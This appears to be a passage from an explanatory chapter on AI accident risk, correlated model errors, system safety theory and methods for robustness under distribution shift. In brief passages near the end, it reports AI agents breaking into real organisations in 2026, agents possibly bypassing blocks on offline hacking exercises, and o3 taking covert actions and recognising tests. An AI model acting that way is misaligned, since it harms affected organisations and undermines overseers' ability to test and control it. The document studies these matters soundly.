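Organisations could reduce this risk by using different models, if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

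| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

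These results matter for safety when a developer uses one model to check another. Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever two models disagree, and the second model is wrong on 20% of the cases that the first gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the check misses 6.7% of the first model's errors. If they do so in 60% of those cases, it misses 12%. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

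The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of this increase is desirable, since unqualified applicants should rank low everywhere. But if one employer's model wrongly ranks a qualified applicant low, the next employer's model is also more likely to do so.

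The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will agree on an answer that counts as wrong. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and job applications, not failures in deployment, so we can't use them to estimate ρ for hospitals or power grids. But they do show that buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

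### Complex and tightly coupled systems

Different failures can also combine into a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of such accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that meet two conditions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them as follows:

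- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand.
- Tight coupling means that the parts depend closely on one another, so a change in one quickly affects the rest.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gives a dam as an example of tight coupling, since the failure of one component brings down others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and staff can delay or reverse a mistaken decision. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, the effects of an unexpected interaction spread before the operators work out what is happening.

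Perrow doubted that engineers could solve this by adding safety devices, because each device also makes the system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would have extremely serious consequences.

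In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply normal accident theory to AI. They argue that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and therefore more prone to normal accidents. Autonomous weapons concern them because a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

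### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts that complexity and coupling raise the risk but rejects the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that Perrow's categories predict accident rates badly. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Manufacturing and mining rank lower on his chart, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents.

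The nuclear record is ambiguous, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledge. Its many near misses could be evidence of good defences or of good luck. Their stronger objection is that engineers largely choose how complex and tightly coupled a system will be. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Engineers can also remove a hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one. They can limit the effects of an accident without foreseeing every cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a ship, which can carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way it might sink.

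Leveson and colleagues also distinguish safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but reliable components can still cause an accident together. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during its descent in 1999, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software was designed to treat that signal as proof of landing, so it shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and that testing each part separately can't establish it.

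A machine learning model with an excellent test score can therefore still be part of an unsafe system. An unreliable model can be part of a safe system if the design limits the harm from its errors, and engineers may have more control over the design than over the model's behaviour under p*.

### A hypothetical false alarm over the Bering Strait

Arnold and Toner describe a fictional accident that meets both of Perrow's conditions. A US missile-defence system called Global Eye scans sensor data and can launch interceptors without waiting for human approval, because a few seconds' delay could let a missile through. Unusual atmospheric conditions produce a glare on the horizon, which Global Eye classifies as a series of missile launches, and it fires its interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

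The story is hypothetical, but Arnold and Toner based it partly on real events, neither of which involved machine learning. In 1983, a Soviet computer system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, stopped the error by correctly judging the report to be false. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, under pressure, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down.

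In the scenario, the glare is an out-of-distribution input that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Perrow's theory explains how the error spreads. The American and Chinese systems interact although nobody designed them to work together, and neither side can see the other's reasons for acting. The coupling is tight because each side believes that waiting could be fatal.

Leveson's approach would draw attention to decisions outside the classifier. The designers allowed one kind of evidence to trigger a launch. They could have required confirmation from a radar, which would not respond to glare, or from a person. The two governments could have agreed on a way to warn each other about interceptor launches. The Chinese radar worked correctly, so making it more reliable would not have helped.

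The scenario shows how an ordinary classification error could have extreme consequences, but it is weak evidence that this will happen. It depends on every safeguard being missing or failing, and on the Chinese commanders responding to a few interceptors with a strike. A real early-warning system would probably use several kinds of sensor, and Petrov's decision shows that officers do not always believe an alarm.

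### Why Google DeepMind expects few severe mistakes

The most detailed argument against worrying about such disasters comes from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In a mistake, as they use the word, the AI system causes harm unknowingly. Shah and colleagues consider it "relatively implausible" that a mistake alone could do severe harm, by which they mean an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. They give several reasons:

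1. Where misuse is possible, people already build defences against deliberate attackers. Defences that can stop somebody who is looking for a weakness should also stop an undirected error.
2. Where there is no attacker, industries use testing and other safety engineering. These methods have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI mistakes, as long as people continue to apply them.
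3. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so they should become rarer as AI systems improve, and many people are already working on that.
4. Very few settings allow a handful of innocent actions to cause severe harm. Governments can simply ban AI systems from these.

They also recommend shields and staged deployment as precautions. A shield is a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect. One such system kept a data centre's AI-controlled cooling within safe limits. Staged deployment means starting in low-stakes settings and moving to higher-stakes ones as developers find and fix problems. Companies have done this with self-driving cars.

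Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. The first is that an AI system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, whose risks scientists have already identified. The second is military use, where competition might lead governments to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The missile-defence scenario falls under the second exception, so it does not contradict their argument.

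The argument also leaves out goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues classify as misalignment and do consider a serious source of severe harm. Even if they are right about mistakes, distribution shift could still lead to severe harm by causing goal misgeneralisation.

### Where the argument is weaker

The argument is convincing for most uses of AI. A wrong invoice, a misread X-ray, or even a fatal car crash cannot significantly harm humanity. But several of the argument's steps depend on conditions that may not hold in the uses where an error could do the most harm.

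Testing is less useful when even one failure would be too many. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers typically require critical computer systems to fail less than once in a billion uses. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests, or 95 years at one test a second, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

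Engineers normally make up for this by understanding almost completely how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because a model's internal workings come from training and are opaque. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler, conventionally engineered guards, much like the shields that Shah and colleagues propose. This works well for a cooling system, where ordinary thermometers can detect unsafe temperatures, but less well for a self-driving car, where the guard may itself need machine learning to recognise other vehicles.

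Safety engineering also improves by learning from failures. High-pressure steam engines caused many accidents in the early nineteenth century, before engineers understood the engines well enough to prevent them. According to *System safety* (2018), Leveson's reasons for studying whole systems include that technology changes quickly and that people are less able to learn from experience. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing for new technologies when some failures are tolerable, but not for systems that are too important to fail. Near misses can supply some of the missing experience if somebody notices and reports them.

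Staged deployment depends on the dangerous conditions occurring while the stakes are still low. If a trigger occurs about once in 20 years, a two-year rollout has a 90% chance of missing it. A developer could complete every stage carefully and still have the model fail at all its sites at once. Missile defence may have no suitable middle stage, because exercises cannot reproduce the confusion of a real attack.

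The comparison with human mistakes is also imperfect. A thousand doctors differ in training, habits and temperament, whereas a thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots. Industries have learned to contain errors that mostly happen separately, and that experience may not apply when many copies fail at once. Improving the model does not necessarily lower the total risk. If a new version makes half as many errors per use but people use it three times as much, expected harm rises by half. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to become potentially more harmful as AI systems act more independently.

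Competition weakens the assumption that people will continue to apply good safety practices. Shah and colleagues raise this concern mainly about military uses, but companies face similar pressure. Arnold and Toner cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that did not use machine learning. Boeing developed and tested it under extreme time pressure to compete with Airbus, and two crashed, killing hundreds of people. Managers may also undermine their own safety policies. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

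A ban on AI in extreme-stakes settings would help only if it covered the right decisions. Shah and colleagues cite a statement by the leaders of the United States and China that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such control would not prevent the accident in Arnold and Toner's scenario, where the AI system launches only interceptors and people order the retaliatory strike.

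Shah and colleagues may still be right to rank mistakes below misuse and misalignment, but given these objections, the ranking seems least certain for systems that are widely shared, fast and impossible to test under realistic conditions. The threshold for severe harm also matters, because a failure that killed several hundred people would fall below it, even though most governments would try hard to prevent one.

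### The record so far

AI accidents have killed people, including the pedestrian in Tempe, and caused other serious losses. Arnold and Toner list wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, and a biased hospital algorithm that may have led to worse care for patients of colour. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations. No AI accident has caused a civilisation-scale disaster or come close to one.

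The absence of such a disaster is only modest evidence about its probability. If the annual chance were 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of none in ten years. The record makes a high annual risk unlikely but cannot distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Past years also become a poorer guide to future ones as companies and governments give AI systems more control.

Smaller accidents also provide little evidence about the later stages of a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the initial failure from its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. Each needs its own evidence. The breaches of 2026 are evidence that agents can get past some safeguards, but not that the resulting damage would spread through a whole society or that people could not repair it.

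A good safety record can also make an accident more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research on "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because the shortcuts are more efficient and nothing goes wrong. The system keeps working until an emergency requires its parts to coordinate closely again, and by then the staff are no longer prepared.

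## Methods for making systems hold up under shift

Engineers can limit the damage from a model's errors by designing the rest of the system carefully. They can also try to prevent the errors, either by training a model that performs better under new conditions or by not using it in those conditions. Each method assumes something about the deployment distribution p* and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

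### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set to examine whether a model with a higher score under p0 also does better under p*, as a developer might hope. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and had paid workers check them under the original instructions. Models still scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

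Chance cannot explain such a loss, because the margin of error was about one point. Another suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed and better models lost slightly less. Across all the models,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so each point gained on the old test brought a little more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, the models' scores almost returned to their original level.

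Many other shifts follow a similar pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from very simple ones to deep networks, on pairs of test sets. They plotted each model's accuracy under p0 against its accuracy under shift, and the points fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under p0) + b

Here a and b depend on the shift, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table shows how well the line fits. An R² of 1 would mean that accuracy under p0 predicts shifted accuracy perfectly.

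| Task | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Second test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wild animals, models pre-trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wild animals, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

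If a = 1 and b = −0.5 for some shift, a model with 90% accuracy under p0 would have about 78% accuracy under the shift, and a model with 99% would have about 97%. The better model loses far fewer percentage points, but its error rate more than triples, while the weaker model's roughly doubles. An operator who plans around the error rate measured before release would therefore underestimate the error rate under the shift by a larger factor with the better model.

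In Miller and colleagues' experiments, using a bigger model, training longer or adding more data from the same source improved performance under shift only as much as the higher ordinary score predicted.

The linear relationship between accuracy under p0 and accuracy under shift does not hold for every task. In one task, models had to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy under p0 ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. This large spread is an example of underspecification. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse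 under shift. A developer needs some labelled cases from a new application to know which pattern it will follow.

### Gains beyond the line

Because better models usually do better everywhere, a higher score under shift does not show that a method made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure effective robustness, the gain beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

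ρ(f) = acc*(f) − β(acc0(f))

Here acc0 and acc* are the model's accuracy before and after the shift, and β gives the accuracy after the shift of a standard model with the same acc0. On the 2019 line, for example, a model that scores 80% on the old ImageNet test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A useless method can still raise effective robustness if it greatly lowers accuracy before the shift and slightly lowers accuracy after it. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether accuracy after the shift rises.

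"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's score on the original test set predicts, on natural shifts such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, predicted little about robustness to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small. Three of the best models had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points. Another model, trained on the same 300 million Google images as one of those three, had −0.2.

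A much larger gain came a year later with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, so it needs no training on ImageNet. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), classifying images this way reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

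Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted CLIP to ImageNet. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on seven shifted datasets fell slightly. It improved clearly only on the second ImageNet test set, which is most like the original, and it lost 4.7 points on artistic renditions of the same objects. The extra training had apparently taught it patterns specific to ImageNet.

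CLIP differed from earlier models both in its data and in learning from captions. To separate the two effects, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained models on ImageNet photographs with captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, which suggests that CLIP's greater robustness came from its data.

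Wider training data helps mainly by extending p0 to cover more of p*. It does not necessarily make a model better at handling inputs still outside p0. CLIP's training data contained almost no images similar to handwritten digits, and it classified only 88% of such digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Its developers called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset would leave nothing out-of-distribution.

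Fitting a general model to one task still has a drawback. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, including WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of three shifted datasets | Average of two sets of difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 68.4% | 62.6% | 52.5% |
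| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 66.6% | 50.0% |

Averaging the weights avoids most of the damage. But when the researchers altered the images to mislead the models, all three versions had almost zero accuracy, so training on broad data gave no protection against a deliberate attack.

### How much current language models lose

Testing a language model under shift is harder because its training data is very broad and companies rarely publish it. Researchers usually take an existing test, change something that should not affect the answers, and measure how much performance drops. *TREAT* (2025) altered programming tasks, such as by adding misleading comments. *Brittlebench* (2026) changed how multiple-choice questions were worded and presented. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) had models work out what short programs would do,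 then changed the inputs. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions.

| Test | Model | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *TREAT* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% |
| *TREAT* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.5% |
| *TREAT* | GPT-4o | More than 20% |
| *Brittlebench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 to 6.5 points, depending on the change (average 2.6) |
| *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* | GPT-5.2 | About a fifth, from 99.1% |
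| *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* | GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 14.7 points |

Some recent models therefore still lose accuracy under changes that would hardly trouble a person, but the size of the loss varies greatly. GPT-5.2's almost perfect score on the original programs did not predict its loss on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro lost no accuracy on the same test, so not all leading models have this weakness.

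It is unclear whether reasoning at length before answering makes a model more robust. In *TREAT*, performance fell much less for models that reasoned at length than for those that answered directly. In the test with typing errors, GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy in both modes on clean questions, but the errors reduced its accuracy more when it reasoned at length. The two tests used different tasks and different changes to the input, and the second had samples of only 100 questions. Reasoning at length may help a model recognize that a comment is misleading, but it may also add steps in which a misread word can cause further mistakes.

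Changes of style seem to matter less. *aiXamine* (2026) tested models on sentences rewritten in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry or tweets, and on sentences with some words changed. GPT-5 averaged 89.5%, ranging from 82.9% on the more heavily altered biblical sentences to 94.5% on one of the word-level changes.

Models do much worse when a question has no valid answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four older or smaller models on increasingly severe changes to questions. Their accuracy fell gently until the last level, which included questions with impossible premises. At that level, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65%, down from 98% on unchanged questions, and the other three scored between 41% and 46%. All four models failed nearly all the questions with impossible premises. This weakness is worrying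 because impossible tasks also played a part in the AI agents' attacks on real organisations in 2026.

These tests probably understate how difficult some deployments are. Typing errors don't change the meaning of a question, but a model used in a new country or hospital may need facts it has never learned.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare kind of case has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the procedure looks for the model weights θ that achieve

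min over θ of ( max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)] )

where ℓ is the loss on one case and E_g is the average over group g. During training, the procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

The method assumes that p* is a mixture of the same groups, in any proportions. The average loss over a mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst group, so a model that does well on every group also does well on any mixture of them. Unlike importance weighting, the method does not require knowing the new proportions in advance.

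In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group distributionally robust optimization on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

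| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation and adjustment for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Regularisation here means penalising large weights, which prevents the network from fitting every training image perfectly. A network that fits them all has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing to improve. On two other datasets, group DRO without extra regularisation was hardly better than ordinary training. When the network cannot fit every image, group DRO keeps the loss down on the 56 unusual images, which ordinary training would fit poorly. The adjustment gives small groups extra priority, because a network is more likely to memorise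 a small group than to learn a rule from it.

A simpler remedy is to show the model examples from rare groups more often during training. With a wider search over settings, this brought accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 88.0%, close to group DRO's 91.4%. But on a test of whether two sentences agree or contradict each other, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

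Group DRO works well when developers already know which shortcut a model might take. For example, a hospital that knows its scanners differ could define a group for each combination of scanner and diagnosis. The method needs group labels on the training data and enough examples in each group, though Sagawa and colleagues found some evidence that imperfect groups still help. It gives no guarantee for a group that is missing from the data, such as waterbirds on city streets if nobody photographed any.

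### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training also prepares for the worst case, but it searches for difficult inputs instead of relying on groups in the data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

E averages over training cases drawn from p0. For each case, an attacker picks the change δ that causes the highest loss, from a set S of allowed changes. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For images, S might contain every change that alters each pixel by no more than a tiny amount. The method therefore assumes that each deployment input is a training-like input plus a change from S, and that the change does not alter the correct answer.

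Language is harder because nobody can list all the ways to rephrase a sentence. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research used human attackers instead. They wanted a story generator that never added an injury to a story, as a harmless stand-in for a system where one failure would be catastrophic. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if an injury seemed even slightly possible.

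Researchers attacked a classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the examples that fooled it. In the first round, contractors wrote the examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
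| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The remaining failures also seemed less blatant. In a small sample, the worst failure of the original classifier was a text in which a character had plainly lost a hand, while the worst failure of the final one only implied that somebody's father had died. But an attacker could still find a failure in under half an hour, and the researchers found more blatant failures in their own classifier than the contractors had.

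The result on ordinary text shows how hard it is to measure high reliability. Both classifiers missed about 0.08% of the injuries, but with only two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so adversarial training may have made ordinary failures much rarer or not changed their rate at all. The low rate came largely from the strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Those rejections did little harm here, because the generator could propose another sentence and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a system that has to act on every case can't reject so many.

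Training a model to resist attacks does not reliably help it under natural shifts. Taori and colleagues took image models trained to withstand tiny pixel changes and tested them on neighbouring video frames, where objects barely move. On one video dataset, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate under the shift than expected from their accuracy on standard images. But the training had lowered their general accuracy so much that, for a common type of network, accuracy under the shift was 8.5 points lower than without the training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports that a version of CLIP designed for robustness did worse than ordinary CLIP on a set of difficult natural photographs.

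### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Another approach uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to determine which patterns a model should rely on. Suppose signs of disease in the lungs indicate the right diagnosis for 75% of patients at every hospital, while a marker in the corner of the X-ray does so for 90% at one hospital and 80% at another. If the two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, the marker is right for 85% of the combined patients, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on the marker. An invariance method produces a model that relies on the lung signs, because their relationship to the diagnosis is the same at both hospitals.

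Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this idea into a condition on the model. It splits the model into a part φ that computes features from the input and a simple classifier w that uses them. It then looks for features such that a single w is the best possible classifier in every environment d:

w minimises e_d(w ∘ φ) for every training environment d

where e_d is the error in environment d and w ∘ φ means applying φ and then w. Features that include the marker fail the condition, because each hospital would need its own classifier to make the best use of them. Other methods make the features themselves look statistically alike in all environments. CORAL, for example, matches their averages and the way they vary together.

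All these methods assume that a pattern that is stable across the training environments will also be stable under p*. If the marker had been right for 90% of patients at both hospitals, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it, and the model could fail at a third hospital without markers.

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of such methods but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. The study gave each method the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total. Each test used an environment absent from the model's training data.

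| Method | Average accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2% |
| Ordinary training | 67.0% |
| IRM | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, with environments as groups | 65.5% |

None of the methods beat ordinary training by more than one point. Ordinary training also did better than the best published results on four standard datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, varied the training images at random and tuned the settings carefully. Some earlier methods may have appeared to work only because their inventors compared them with weak baselines.

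IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz normally chose them using held-out data from the training environments. On a dataset of coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes, IRM then reached 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose the settings using labelled data from the new environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could produce a better model, but choosing settings with held-out training data did not find it. They do not count the second comparison as a valid test, because a developer would not normally have labels from the new environment.

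Results on medical data were similar. The study that tested an intensive-care sepsis model on later patients also tested invariance methods, and the models they produced were no more robust than those from ordinary training.

These results do not refute the idea of invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether their datasets were a fair test, since there is little reason to expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons. They suggest that someone who needs to classify cartoons should collect and label a few. This advice is sensible, but it only helps when a developer can foresee the new conditions.

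### Limits on use

The methods so far are meant to make a model less sensitive to change. An operator can instead reduce the change by using the model only in conditions like those it was tested in. A driverless car, for example, might be limited to certain roads, speeds and weather. This moves the deployment distribution p* closer to p0 without changing the model.

In the earlier fog example, the model was always wrong in fog, which made up 10% of deployment cases, so its overall error was 10.9%. If the operator never uses the model in fog, its error falls to the 1% it has elsewhere. A realistic check will miss some of the fog. If it catches 80% of foggy cases, the model handles 92% of all cases, and its error on them is (0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) / 0.92, or about 3.2%.

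A fallback has to handle the cases excluded from the model's use. A cleaning robot can stop and wait, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. The fallback may also need to work in the same conditions that the model could not handle. For example, a car may hand control to a human driver in fog, but that driver may have little practice driving in fog because the car usually drives.

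Staged rollout gives developers labelled cases from p*, which they usually lack. In the same example, even 10,000 test cases from p0 could easily contain no fog. A pilot of 100 typical deployment cases would contain about ten foggy ones, with about a 0.003% chance of containing none. On average, the pilot would produce around 11 errors instead of one, and the developer could find the cause before expanding the rollout.

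This works only if the pilot resembles the full deployment. A pilot in July may contain no fog, and one at a well-staffed hospital may reveal little about a hospital with few staff. Conditions can also change after the rollout, so the operator has to keep checking whether the limits still hold.

Limits also need enforcement. Anthropic, for example, ran hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline but turned out to be online. Blocking access technically is safer than assuming a system is offline, though agents may try to bypass the block. Limits also reduce what a product can do, so a company that keeps them may lose customers to one that does not.

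### Making safety training carry over

Developers train language models to behave safely, for example by refusing dangerous requests or admitting that a task is impossible, but this training covers a limited set of situations. Users and agents then produce situations outside that set. A model may have learned a general principle that applies to them, or only how to behave in the training examples.

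Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and these became more than thirty times rarer even in tests that differed from the training tasks, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden examples. The improvement could be smaller in real use, though, because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

Training on a wider range of situations also seems to help. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained on a broader set of impossible tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released model. Like adding a missing group to the training data, this method requires developers to know which group is missing, and Anthropic recognised only after the breaches that these tasks were important.

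Emergent misalignment suggests that good behaviour might also spread from narrow training. When Wang and colleagues repaired their misaligned model with a few examples of secure code, the repair spread to questions unrelated to programming, as the misalignment had. However, the repair restored behaviour the model had shown before, which may be much easier than teaching it to behave well in situations it has never handled correctly.

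The table sets out what each method assumes about deployment and the best evidence for it.

| Method | Assumption about p* | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wider training data | It mostly lies within the wider p0 | CLIP reduced the accuracy gap under shift by up to 75%, but got only 88% of handwritten digits right |
| Group DRO | It is a mixture of known groups | Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell by 3.6 points |
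| Adversarial training | Its inputs resemble the attacks used in training | Ziegler and colleagues doubled the time needed to find a failure, without a measurable change on ordinary text |
| Invariance methods | Patterns shared by the training environments still hold | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no gain of more than one point over ordinary training |
| Limits on use and staged rollout | Operators can recognise and exclude untested conditions, and pilots resemble full use | In the invented fog example, error falls from 10.9% to 3.2% when a check catches 80% of the fog |
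| Broader safety training | New situations call for principles the model has already learned | Covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike its training, partly because it recognised tests |

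## The case for robustness research and the objections to it

Engineers' current methods for handling distribution shift give only partial protection, and supporters of robustness research see this as a reason to do more of it. Their argument starts from accident risk and has four premises:

1. Good intentions do not prevent these failures. A developer who wants no harm can still release a system that causes it under p*.
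2. Testing before release cannot cover all the conditions that the system will meet.
3. Some failures give no warning, and some do damage that nobody can undo.
4. Technical research can make such failures rarer or less harmful, and it helps more if it comes before deployment.

They conclude that researchers should study how AI systems behave under distribution shift before anyone relies on those systems where the stakes are high.

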